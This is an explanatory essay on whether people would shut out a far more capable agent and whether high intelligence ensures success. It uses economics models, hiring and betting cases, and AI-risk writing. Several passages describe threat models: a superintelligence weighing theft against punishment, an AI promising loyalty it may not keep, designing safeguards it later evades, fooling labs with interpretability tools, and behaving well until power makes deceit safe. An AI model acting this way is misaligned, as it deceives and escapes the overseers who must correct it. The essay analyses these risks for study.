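# Would a Far More Capable Agent Be Shut Out, and Does Very High Intelligence Guarantee Success?

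## What is being claimed, and what do intelligence, power and dealing mean here?

In economics and AI research, an agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Writers on advanced AI have asked what would happen if one agent were far more intelligent than everyone around it, and two answers are common. The exclusion claim is that the others will at some point find such an agent too dangerous to deal with, and will refuse to trade with it, employ it or play against it. The sufficiency claim is that very high intelligence is enough for social and economic success, so the agent will do better than others in bargaining, markets and politics whatever else it lacks.

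Stu Ungar, a card player, ran into something like exclusion as a teenager. According to a 2006 essay in The New York Review of Books, he was beating the best gin rummy players on the East Coast at fourteen, and by sixteen nobody would play him. Sky Sports reports that he let opponents see the bottom card of the deck and gave them the better position, but still ran out of high-stakes games. He had beaten the acknowledged best gin player of the day by 86 games to none. In the late 1970s the most prestigious gin tournaments in Las Vegas banned him, according to Card Player, and he turned to poker.

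Ungar's behavior also put people off playing him. His biographers describe a taunter and a braggart who wanted to destroy people more than he wanted their money, and who "scared away potential opponents" as a result. Other professionals keep rich amateurs coming back for years. One such professional told the essay's author that he tries to make people feel "it's very classy to lose". The anecdote therefore doesn't show how much of the refusal was due to Ungar's ability and how much to his behavior.

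An everyday example of the sufficiency claim is the negotiator who always gets good terms. Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down*, profiled Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells an AI system that haggles with car dealers. Shefska says it gets better deals than most people could and has saved customers thousands of dollars. He is describing his own product, but the basic idea is plausible. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial market, people represented by a stronger AI model did get better outcomes. This kind of advantage is still far from sufficiency, because saving $2,000 on every car doesn't by itself make someone rich or win them an election.

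### How the two claims bear on each other

If an agent can get what it wants only through dealings that others are free to decline, and they all decline, then it fails however intelligent it is, and the sufficiency claim is false of it. But an agent can also find willing partners all its life and still fail, through bad luck, lack of money, or some weakness unrelated to the dealings themselves. For example, people kept playing poker with Ungar, who won the World Series of Poker three times and an estimated $30 million at cards over his lifetime, yet he died broke, having lost money at the racetrack and spent much of the rest on drugs. Evidence against the sufficiency claim is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone shuts out very capable agents.

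Exclusion also depends on others recognizing the agent's ability, so an agent that can pass for an ordinary one may keep all its partners. A pool hustler loses the first few games on purpose so that his victims won't see how good he is and leave. Ungar, his biographers say, did not understand how to do this. The CarEdge system does a mild version of it by contacting dealers under alias details.

Other agents do not need partners at all. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models this as a small game. A superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans, wants zinc that humans own. It gives no weight to human welfare. It can buy the zinc, for a payoff of E, or steal it. Theft has a payoff of S if it goes unpunished and −P if it is punished. S is more than E because the thief saves the price, so S > E > −P. After a theft, the humans lose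 H if they do nothing and C if they take the zinc back and impose a penalty.

The game can be solved by working backwards from the last move. If C is smaller than H, the humans will punish a theft, and the superintelligence foresees this and buys. If C is larger than H, they will let the theft go, so it steals. Refusing to sell makes no difference when C is larger, because the superintelligence was not going to buy anyway. When C is smaller, the humans can refuse and enforce their refusal. The power to exclude therefore depends on the power to punish, at least when the thing wanted already exists and can be carried off.

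Thompson goes on to use that last condition, since nobody can steal zinc that no one has mined yet. If people threaten to produce only enough to live on, a superintelligence that wants their future output may have to pay for it in advance. He adds that people may be able to flee to a rival superintelligence, and that even one without rivals, if it is patient, will take only part of what people make, because ruined subjects produce less. On his account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave it, and it cares only about the short run.

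All of this assumes that what humans produce is worth having, since withholding labour is a strong threat only against someone who would be worse off without it. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that trade need not always be more profitable than taking the other side's land or sunlight. He gives the example of horses, which can end up at the glue factory because their work is not always worth the hay it takes to keep them alive.

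### Three meanings of intelligence

So far "intelligent" has gone undefined, and the sufficiency claim can be plausible, doubtful or empty depending on what one puts there.

Psychologists often use "intelligence" to mean the reasoning ability that IQ tests measure. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* quotes one such definition, a "very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning and solving problems. A typical test item shows a sequence of shapes and asks which shape continues it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that these tests are among the most stable and reliable in psychology, and that scores predict academic performance well. But an IQ score shows only where a person stands relative to other people. Testers scale the results to an average of 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 in the United States. Ungar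 reportedly had an IQ of 185, but fewer than one person in a hundred million would score that high on this scale, so the figure deserves some doubt. The scale has no clear meaning for a machine far beyond any human, which is why Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure.

In talk about AI, people often use "intelligence" to mean technical skill instead, such as writing software, proving theorems and designing experiments. Many AI companies are working hardest to automate this kind of skill. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research and development would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. Whether or not he is right, technical skill is worth distinguishing from social skill, because some excellent engineers are poor at judging how other people will react.

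In its broadest sense, intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and a recent survey, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), still treats theirs as one of the main definitions. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recalls offering roughly this definition in conversation and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. He concluded that this definition would make Stalin "the most intelligent person who ever lived". Patel, who thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, took this as a reason to give the definition up.

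If intelligence means success in getting what one wants, the claim that very high intelligence guarantees success is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it. Any brilliant person who failed at politics would count as less intelligent for having failed. Legg and Hutter note a version of this problem in animal research. If success were measured by survival or number of offspring, they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

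Their own formal measure is harder to catch out than the slogan. It is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over all computable environments μ of a certain kind. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The result is a weighted total over a huge range of situations. Stalin succeeded in one, and nobody knows how he would have done as a grain merchant in Lisbon. But by the same token the formula gives no support to the sufficiency claim. An agent could score superbly overall and still do badly in the particular environment at issue here, a society of people who can refuse to deal with it.

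*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes a more useful definition for this purpose, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Under this definition, intelligence is only one part of what helps people get their way. Others include money, allies, legal authority and a trustworthy face. The sufficiency claim is then that enough intelligence will make up for a shortage of all the others, and that could be false. Testing it requires a measure of intelligence that does not already include the success to be explained, which in practice means reasoning ability or skill at particular tasks.

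### Power and the terms of dealing

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think that power matters more than intelligence for judging the effects of AI. A mayor who can close a street has power over traffic that a cleverer traffic engineer lacks. The capability gap between two parties is how much more able one of them is at the tasks that matter in their dealings. The gap varies by task. A grandmaster is far ahead of a beginner at chess but perhaps not ahead at all at haggling over the price of a sofa.

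The remaining terms come from economics, and a used car sale illustrates most of them. If a buyer values a car at $10,000 and the dealer could get $7,000 for it at auction, a deal gains them $3,000 in total compared with walking away. This total gain is the surplus. Distributive bargaining is arguing over how to split it. Bargaining is integrative when the two find terms that enlarge the total, for example if the buyer can collect the car today and the dealer badly needs the space.

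A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. If a second dealer offers the same car for $9,000, the buyer can walk away from the first and still be $1,000 better off, so the surplus from dealing with the first dealer shrinks to $2,000. An agent's outside option can also be to take things by force. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which discusses bargains with AI systems whose goals differ from ours, the least that an AI will accept depends on its outside option, which depends on its capabilities. An AI with a fair chance of seizing control will want a lot in return for not trying.

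Adverse selection occurs when the better-informed side offers mainly deals that are bad for the other side, as when dealers offer cars they know are broken to customers who cannot tell. It is one reason a sensible buyer might refuse a deal that looks good.

A principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent, in a narrower sense than before, is whoever carries it out. When a car owner hires a mechanic, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. Agency rent is the amount an agent earns beyond the cost of its service because the principal cannot see all that the agent knows and does. If the mechanic knows that a repair took one hour but bills for three, the pay for the other two hours is agency rent.

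Commitment means binding oneself to a later action in a way that others can rely on. A borrower who pledges a house commits to repaying, because the bank can take the house. Commitment requires both the binding and others' ability to rely on it. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if an AI could truly bind itself, humans could not tell it from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self, so they could not rely on its promise.

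### Why the claims matter for AI risk

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes two ways AI systems might come to control the future. On the rapid route, a superhuman system destroys humanity using new technology or strategic scheming. On the gradual route, AI systems accumulate power and resources because they are so much more intelligent than people. Exclusion has little to do with the rapid route, but the gradual one depends largely on jobs, trade and persuasion, where people have a say. Grace points out that an AI's influence would depend on whether anyone employs it, pays it or listens to it, and that employers have a reason to prefer someone else while they cannot tell what an AI's values are. She worries that a very persuasive system might talk people into handing over power anyway.

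Narayanan and Kapoor describe the disagreement using a chain that leads from capability to power to loss of control. They expect capabilities to keep increasing, and want to prevent that increase from leading to power. Most people who fear superintelligence think it will lead to power, and hope instead to give the powerful system good aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the exclusion claim from the pessimists' side, but they offer advice rather than a prediction. They say people should not make deals with an AI that may become a superintelligence, because once it did, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. In their scenario, the gradual route turns into the other one. They mention the East India Company, which often began its operations in India by making deals with local factions. It offered to back Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, as ruler of Bengal. He could have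 refused, but he accepted, and not long afterwards the Company effectively ruled Bengal itself.

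## Why might weaker parties refuse to deal with a far more capable one?

Mir Jafar knew what the East India Company was offering him, but he could not know what it would do once he had helped it. Anyone who deals with a far more capable party faces some version of this problem, and the argument for the exclusion claim starts from it. The more capable party can better foresee where each possible deal would lead, so it can propose deals that benefit it at the other side's expense. The other side cannot tell these from good deals, so it does better to refuse every proposal, including those that would have helped it.

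A cautious buyer might refuse to deal because offering less may not work, as a used-car sale shows.

### A seller who chooses the car

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a buyer who values a working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing. Only the salesman knows which cars work, and the price is $8,000. If q is the chance that the car works, the buyer's expected gain is 10,000q − 8,000, so buying pays only if q is above 80%.

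Suppose that 90 of the 100 cars on the lot work. If the salesman knew no more than the buyer and brought out a car at random, the buyer would gain $1,000 on average by buying it. But the salesman knows which cars work, and suppose he could get $7,000 at auction for a working car and nothing for a broken one. Selling the buyer a working car then earns him $1,000 more than the auction would, while selling a broken one earns him $8,000 more. If he is willing to cheat, he brings out a broken one, so the large share of working cars on the lot doesn't protect the buyer.

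Offering less makes this worse. A buyer who thinks the car has a 60% chance of working will pay at most $6,000. No honest salesman will sell a working car for that, because the auction pays more, so the low offer attracts only people with broken cars. A buyer who realizes this should offer nothing. The buyer and an honest salesman then lose the $3,000 surplus they could have shared.

A cleverer salesman can also judge his customers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one who shows working cars to mechanics and broken ones to anyone who looks gullible. An ordinary customer would learn very little from the mechanics' good reviews. They add that collecting more promises or deciding that he has no other option doesn't help the customer, who has to learn to tell good cars from bad ones.

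### Deals with an AI that may outgrow them

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a much larger bargain. A young AI, still weak enough for people to shut down, asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence. In return, it promises to devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI would have neither the honor nor any practical reason to keep its word.

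People often keep promises even when they would gain by cheating. One explanation is that this is partly an accident of evolution. A good reputation is valuable, but its benefits come late, and natural selection could not easily produce creatures that keep their word only when their reputation is at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. On this account, training an AI probably wouldn't produce the same distaste. Even humans often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as Europeans did when they broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist. Still, some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously.

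The practical side of the argument is the lack of any way to punish a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares test it against a case where both sides badly want a deal. An AI lab and its AI know that a reckless rival will, within two months, build a superintelligence that would destroy them both. The lab still could not tell a sincere commitment from a false one, and the AI's own help does not get it very far:

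- The AI could supply theories and software for reading its inner workings, but the lab could not check whether they were sound. A less intelligent AI might be wrong about what it will want later, and a more intelligent one could probably fool the lab.
- It could help to build safeguards. But if it can design robust ones, it can also design ones that it will later get around.
- It could offer a mathematical proof. They reply that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unknown environment and strong enough to mean that the AI will be good for people.

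Unlike the car salesman, who knows whether the car works, the young AI may not know what its later self will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its promise to one made at the age of four, which most adults don't feel bound to keep. A perfect lie detector would therefore not solve the lab's problem. The lab would need to work out how the resulting superintelligence would make decisions.

The argument is strong if the AI's aims will diverge from people's as it becomes more capable and if nobody will be able to hold it to the deal afterwards. It gives much less reason to refuse a deal with an AI that will stay weak. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that weaker AIs may keep deals.

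### When a whole market closes

Buyers can have the same problem even when nobody lies to them. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described a market where owners know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. To put his example in dollars, suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer.

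At a price of $10,000, owners sell only the cars that are worth less than that to them. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to the owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners withdraw their better cars, and the rest are worth only $5,625 on average to buyers. At any price p, the cars on sale are worth an average of only 3p/4 to buyers, so no cars are sold.

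If the owners knew as little as the buyers, the market would work. The average car would be worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, so they could trade at any price in between. The gap in knowledge destroys the market, even though the owners do nothing worse than keep their good cars.

A car's owner knows more about it than a buyer does because he has driven it. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, pointed out that this kind of advantage can also come from ability. They modeled a dealer who posts one price at which he will sell a share and another at which he will buy it. Some of his customers know more than he does about what the share is worth. These "insiders" need not have secret information, and may just be "particularly skillful in processing public information".

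A small example shows how their model works. A share will turn out to be worth 110 or 90, with equal chance, and a fraction m of traders know which. The rest buy or sell equally often for reasons of their own, such as needing cash. Informed traders buy only when the share is worth 110, so at an asking price A the dealer loses 110 − A on each of them. He gains A − 100 on average when an uninformed trader buys. If competition among dealers keeps his profit at zero, then

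m(110 − A) = (1 − m)(A − 100), which gives A = 100 + 10m.

By the same reasoning, the dealer buys at 100 − 10m. He asks 101 when 10% of traders are informed and 104 when 40% are. In effect, uninformed traders pay for his losses to the informed ones. If trading is worth 5 to each uninformed trader, they leave once m exceeds one half. Only informed traders then want to buy, so the dealer has to ask 110, and trade stops. Glosten and Milgrom note that such a market tends to stay closed, because trading would have revealed the hidden information.

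The example can also account for how able the informed traders are. Suppose they are right about the share's value with probability a. The asking price is then 100 + 10m(2a − 1), where m is the fraction of traders who are informed. If 60% are informed, the others leave once a passes about 92%, which is the kind of threshold the exclusion claim needs. But if only 40% are informed, the others never leave, even if the informed traders are always right, because the extra cost never exceeds 4.

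Weaker parties can refuse to deal only if they have a tolerable alternative. Glosten and Milgrom show that if uninformed traders have to trade whatever the price, the market cannot shut down, and those traders keep paying more. At the other extreme, when buyers are sensitive to price, insiders making up 30% of traders can be enough to leave the dealer with no asking price at which he breaks even.

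These traders are anonymous, so when the market closes, it closes to everyone. A dealer who could recognize the informed traders would quote them 110 and 90 and keep serving everyone else at 100. The exclusion claim is about this second situation, where people single out one agent because they know how capable it is.

### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Glosten and Milgrom had to give their uninformed traders some reason of their own to trade. Without one, they would have run into a theorem that Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, had proved. The theorem has four main assumptions:

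- The traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, so none of them needs to trade for any other purpose.
- None of them likes risk for its own sake.
- They agree on how to interpret new evidence, though they may see different evidence.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is acceptable to everyone. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

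Given these assumptions, private information never leads to a trade that leaves anyone better off in expectation. If the traders strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all. Their only remaining reason to trade is the hope of winning a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side is evidence that the bet is bad. Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would not join any club that would have him as a member.

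Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a one-dollar bet. In the version below, Ann and Bob are the bettors, and there are five possible clues about who will win.

| Clue | Probability of the clue | Ann's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann cannot distinguish clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. Bob cannot distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the clue is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, and he also works out a two-thirds chance of winning, so both are keen to bet.

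They should think further. Bob would recognize clue 1 and refuse, so if Ann held "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, the clue would have to be 2, which is bad for her. She should therefore refuse. Similarly, Ann would recognize clue 5 and refuse, so Bob should refuse when he holds "4 or 5". Ann actually holds "3 or 4", so she knows that if Bob accepts, the clue must be 3. The bet is then even, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it.

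Neither Ann nor Bob is cleverer than the other, so people can refuse to bet without a capability gap, though a gap makes the danger easier to notice. A more important factor is whether dealing offers any gain apart from winning. Gin rummy for money is close to a pure bet because every dollar Ungar won came from his opponent. Someone who refused to play him gave up little besides the pleasure of the game, but a company that refuses to hire a brilliant engineer gives up whatever the engineer would have built.

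Some people do bet when they should not, and in Milgrom and Stokey's example a person who stops thinking one step too early still accepts. But Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, found that people do reason this way to some extent. In two-player games, their subjects behaved very differently when the other side had better information than when neither side was informed. They also responded more when the other side's choices were likely to hurt them than when those choices were likely to help. The players differed in information rather than ability, so these experiments don't show how people respond to someone far more capable.

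The capable party also loses from the suspicion it arouses. Pavan and Tirole (2025) show this in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It* for sellers who can secretly learn what their goods are worth. For example, suppose a car is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to its owner, and is worth $6,000 more to any buyer. If everyone is sure that the owner knows nothing about its value, competing buyers will pay $16,000, and she sells. If they expect her to know its value exactly, they will pay only $12,000, because she would keep the better cars. She then gets $13,600 on average, counting the value of the cars she keeps, so being thought knowledgeable costs her $2,400.

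She cannot escape just by promising not to find out, because at a price of $16,000 a secret look would be worth $400 to her on average, and buyers can work this out. Pavan and Tirole call this an expectation trap. Such a seller benefits from convincing buyers that she is "dumb or busy", much as a pool hustler benefits from losing the first few games. The trap requires large gains from trade. When the gains are small, an ignorant owner would keep the car, so buyers already assume that anyone selling is informed.

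### Does a threshold follow?

These arguments explain why someone might refuse a particular deal, but the exclusion claim also requires refusal to set in as capability rises. Let G be what the weaker party gains if the other side behaves well, L what it loses if the other side betrays it, and p the probability of betrayal. Dealing pays if

(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G/(G + L).

For the used car, G is $2,000 and L is $8,000, so p has to be below 20%, which is the same condition as before.

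If G is 100 and L is 1,000, the weaker party can tolerate a probability of betrayal of up to about 9%. If a more capable partner makes both figures ten times larger, the limit is still about 9%, so the extra capability alone gives no reason to refuse. But if G rises to 1,000 and L to 100,000, the limit falls to about 1%. If gains grow faster than losses, the weaker party can accept a larger risk of betrayal from a more capable partner than from an ordinary one.

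How fast losses grow depends a lot on what the deal puts at risk. A car buyer can lose at most the price of the car, however brilliant the salesman is. A company that gives a new accountant full control of its bank account can lose far more than the accountant could save it. In the deal Yudkowsky and Soares consider, people would risk everything they have, so even a small chance of betrayal would be too much.

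A threshold can also appear because betrayal becomes harder to detect. Suppose that people catch and fully undo a fraction d of betrayals, so that the expected loss from a betrayal is (1 − d)L. With G at 100, L at 1,000 and a 20% chance of betrayal, dealing is worthwhile when d is above 60%. People might therefore accept a partner whose schemes they could usually uncover, but would refuse a cleverer one with the same intentions.

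The remaining possibility is that p itself rises with intelligence. A fictional story in the academic literature on AI goals imagines this happening among allied superintelligences. As each one gets smarter, its allies expect it to find better ways of betraying them. They still keep it in the alliance, and it puts much of its new resources into changing its own goals so that they will trust it, or at least think they can. Most of the superintelligences end up caring a little about what the others want. This works only if they can at least partly observe one another's goals, which people may not be able to do with an AI. The story is a thought experiment, not evidence that p does rise, and the economist Robin Hanson denies that smarter agents are generally worse for their employers.

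Grace describes a reluctance to employ AIs whose values can't be verified. This reluctance extends even to a perfectly well-behaved AI, because employers can't rule out that it will do harm. She expects that where trust matters, employers will often prefer people working with less goal-directed software if the AI is only mildly better at the job. If it is much better, they may accept the risk. On this view, distrust keeps out AIs with a small advantage but may let in those with a large one, the opposite of what the exclusion claim predicts. The outcome depends on whether an AI's usefulness grows faster than the damage it could do as it becomes more capable.

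### What would make dealing safe

The simplest remedy is to check the goods, and the check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the car buyer brings a mechanic who detects nine out of ten broken cars. Offering a broken car now earns the salesman $8,000 only one time in ten, or $800 on average. Offering a working one still earns him $1,000 more than the auction would, so he offers a working one. The buyer can rely on a test that the salesman can't easily defeat, without knowing much about his character. But it is unclear whether such a test exists when the other party is far more capable.

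A buyer who can't check a car can still rely on a guarantee, because a salesman who must refund the full price of a broken car gains nothing by selling one. Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem. He also lists brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licenses for doctors and lawyers. All of these rely on someone being able to impose a penalty later. A court can enforce a car guarantee, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, nothing could enforce a guarantee against a superintelligence.

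Yudkowsky and Soares describe a kind of commitment that needs no enforcer. Researchers at MIRI, the institute where both work, wrote programs that could read one another's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could make deals with each other in a similar way, but that people could not join in because they cannot read an AI's mind well enough.

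Small stakes help even when neither checking nor commitment is possible. Suppose the buyer pays for the car at $200 a month for forty months, and can stop as soon as it breaks down. A car that never worked now costs him $200 instead of $8,000. His possible gain is still $2,000, so he can tolerate about a 91% chance that the car is broken. The salesman also has much less to gain from cheating him. But dealing in small steps is safe only if the other party doesn't become more dangerous along the way. An AI that gains a little power from each deal could behave well until it no longer needed to.

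Some researchers therefore want to make deals with misaligned AIs while those AIs are still weak. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concerns AIs that are unlikely to succeed in taking over themselves but could help people stop more dangerous ones built later. Redwood regards credible commitment as a fundamental obstacle here too, and part of the problem is on the human side. An AI that doubts that people will pay what they promised will want better terms to make up for the risk. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is one attempt to reduce that doubt by making it possible for an AI to trust a company's honest offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts are divided over whether such deals are worth considering at all.

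Even with more trust on both sides, there might not be much to trade. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives a less than 80% chance that there will be a large and clearly recognizable range of terms both sides would accept. It also suggests that people are underrating the risks humans would run in such deals.

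## Do people shut out those who are too capable?

Employers, bookmakers, casinos and share dealers sometimes turn people away for being too capable, and some have had to justify their refusals to a court or a regulator. Their reasons often have little to do with being outwitted.

### Employers who prefer the second best

In four experiments reported in *Too Good to Hire?* (Galperin, Hahl, Sterling and Guo, 2020), hiring managers typically preferred moderately capable candidates to extremely capable ones. Greve (2019), in *Hire the Second Best! When the Expert Looks Suspicious*, calls this an odd kind of discrimination, because the managers knew they were choosing the less capable person.

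On Delve, a McGill University podcast, Galperin said managers had told the team before the experiments that they noticed highly qualified applicants but didn't contact them. The managers expected such applicants to leave soon, or to stay but be poorly motivated and hard to manage.

One experiment tested whether these doubts explained the preference. The researchers asked 212 managers how likely they would be to offer someone a corporate finance job at a medium-sized health care company. Each manager read about one candidate, who was either extremely or moderately capable, and learned that he had scored 75 on a company assessment, where 60 was enough for the job. Half were told that the assessment predicted how well he could do the work, and half that it predicted his commitment, such as whether he would stay and be motivated.

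Managers who had heard nothing about commitment were less inclined to hire the extremely capable candidate than the moderately capable one, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Managers who had evidence of commitment, and so thought the extremely capable candidate would stay and use his ability for them, preferred him by nearly as much.

This result may not be robust. When another researcher repeated the experiment in 2021 with 137 people who had hiring experience, they showed no sign of penalizing the extremely capable candidate. When the profiles gave no evidence of commitment, participants rated their likelihood of making an offer at 5.65 out of 7 for that candidate and 5.24 for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. But the repeat was a weak test of how people treat extreme ability, because its participants saw little difference in capability between the two profiles. They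 rated them 6.08 and 5.86, compared with 5.86 and 4.99 in the original experiment.

Being overqualified can even help a woman. Galperin said managers tend to see women as less committed to their careers, and an extra degree or a difficult license counters this impression. Hahl, who was studying this gender difference further with Elizabeth Campbell, also thought overqualification could help women, according to Wiker (2019), in *Study Shows Hiring Managers View Overqualified Job Seekers as Lacking Commitment*. If managers objected to high ability itself, it should count against women too.

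Hahl also suggested that applicants could help themselves a little by leaving out some of their qualifications, though doing so on a site like LinkedIn could make them miss out on better jobs. A recommendation from someone who knows they really want the position may also help. The managers' fears have some basis, since employees who feel overqualified do leave somewhat more often. According to Hahl, they often leave because they become disenchanted with the job.

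### A police force with a maximum score

In March 1996, Robert Jordan and 500 other people took a written test for police jobs in southeastern Connecticut. The test included the Wonderlic, which measures cognitive ability, and Jordan scored 33 on that part. Police officers average 21 or 22, equivalent to an IQ of about 104, according to ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops*. The city of New London interviewed only people who scored between 20 and 27, so it did not interview Jordan. The Los Angeles Times' *PD Not Keen to Hire Owners of High IQs* reported his claim that the official in charge of hiring had told him, "We don't like to hire people that have too high an IQ."

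Jordan sued and lost. The city said it wanted to avoid hiring people who would soon leave, which would waste the money spent training them. The test's manual had warned that overqualified recruits might get bored and quit. In *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was a rational reason, even if the policy was unwise. Jordan had offered evidence that high scorers were no more dissatisfied with their jobs than other people, but the court replied that the city's belief only had to be rational, not correct.

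The case is therefore good evidence of what New London feared, but not evidence that the fear was justified. The city was also stricter than the test's publisher, which gave a range of roughly 18 to 30 for police patrol officers in another document. Jordan would have been above that range too, but many of the people New London excluded would have been within it. They were not exceptionally intelligent, and a city with hundreds of applicants could easily do without them.

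### Bookmakers and winning customers

Bookmakers often limit how much a skilled customer can bet. A bookmaker sets the odds and pays the winners, so it can lose heavily to someone who judges the odds better than it does, and such a customer costs it money for as long as he stays.

The state regulator in Massachusetts asked licensed bookmakers for data on this practice. It measured skill by comparing the odds each customer got with the final odds before betting closed. If someone backs a team at 3 to 1 and the odds fall to 2 to 1 by the start of the game, he probably made a good bet, whether or not the team wins. A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the final odds were more likely to have reduced limits, while the others were more likely to have raised limits. Bookmakers had reduced the limits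 on only 0.64% of accounts, but about 70% of those accounts could bet less than a quarter of the standard maximum. Customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs.

*Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) reports data that Britain's Gambling Commission collected from some of the largest online betting firms. These firms restricted 643,779 of the 14.9 million accounts active in 2024, or 4.31%, and closed about half of those. About 47% of the restricted customers had made a profit over the life of their accounts, compared with 25% of all active customers.

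If those percentages hold across the whole sample, bookmakers had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. Most winners kept full access, presumably because many had just been lucky and were likely to lose their winnings. Bookmakers also restrict many people who are losing, so they can't be looking only for winners.

*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a strategy of looking for odds that were out of line with what other bookmakers were offering. The researchers bet $50 at a time with their own accounts. Within a few months, bookmakers were checking some of their bets by hand, offering them stakes below $50 or refusing the bets altogether, and the researchers gave up. They didn't need to know more about sport than the bookmakers did, because their method relied only on comparing odds.

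Since June 2026, bookmakers in Massachusetts have had to give customers a reason for limiting their bets, a rule that InGame described as the first of its kind in the United States. Some of the early notices appear in Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. The reasons given include suspected coordination with other bettors, attempts to exploit delays in updating odds during live games, and arbitrage (covering every outcome at different bookmakers to lock in a profit). DraftKings told one customer that his betting suggested he was "targeting perceived market inefficiency", which is roughly what any skilled bettor tries to do.

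Bettors whom bookmakers limit can still go to an exchange. An exchange matches customers who want opposite sides of a bet and charges them for the service, so it doesn't lose money when one of them is skilled. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts regulator, recommended letting exchanges and prediction markets into the state. He expected bookmakers to offer fewer kinds of bets and worse odds if the state stopped them from limiting customers. Ordinary bettors would then pay for the skilled ones, as uninformed traders do in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

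### Casinos and card counters

In blackjack, aces and tens left in the deck favor the player, while most low cards favor the casino. A card counter tracks the cards already dealt and bets more when the remaining ones favor him. Thomas Donovan, a retired computer programmer, taught himself to do this and said he had won about $65,000 since 1999. In 2006 a riverboat casino in Indiana banned him from its blackjack tables because he could beat it. The state's governor said Donovan's offense was being "inordinately smart", according to the IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper.

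Whether a casino may bar card counters depends on the state. In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled against a casino that had barred Ken Uston, a famous card counter. It held that only the state's casino commission could decide how blackjack could be played, and the commission had not forbidden counting. The court added that excluding people for playing well might reduce public confidence in the games.

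Donovan asked Indiana's courts to follow this ruling, but in *Donovan v. Grand Victoria Casino & Resort, L.P.* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court sided with the casino, holding that a business owner can exclude anyone for any reason that civil rights law doesn't forbid. New Jersey's rule is the exception. The Indiana court cited decisions like its own from many other states, mostly about racetracks, and a 1978 ruling against Uston by a federal court in Nevada.

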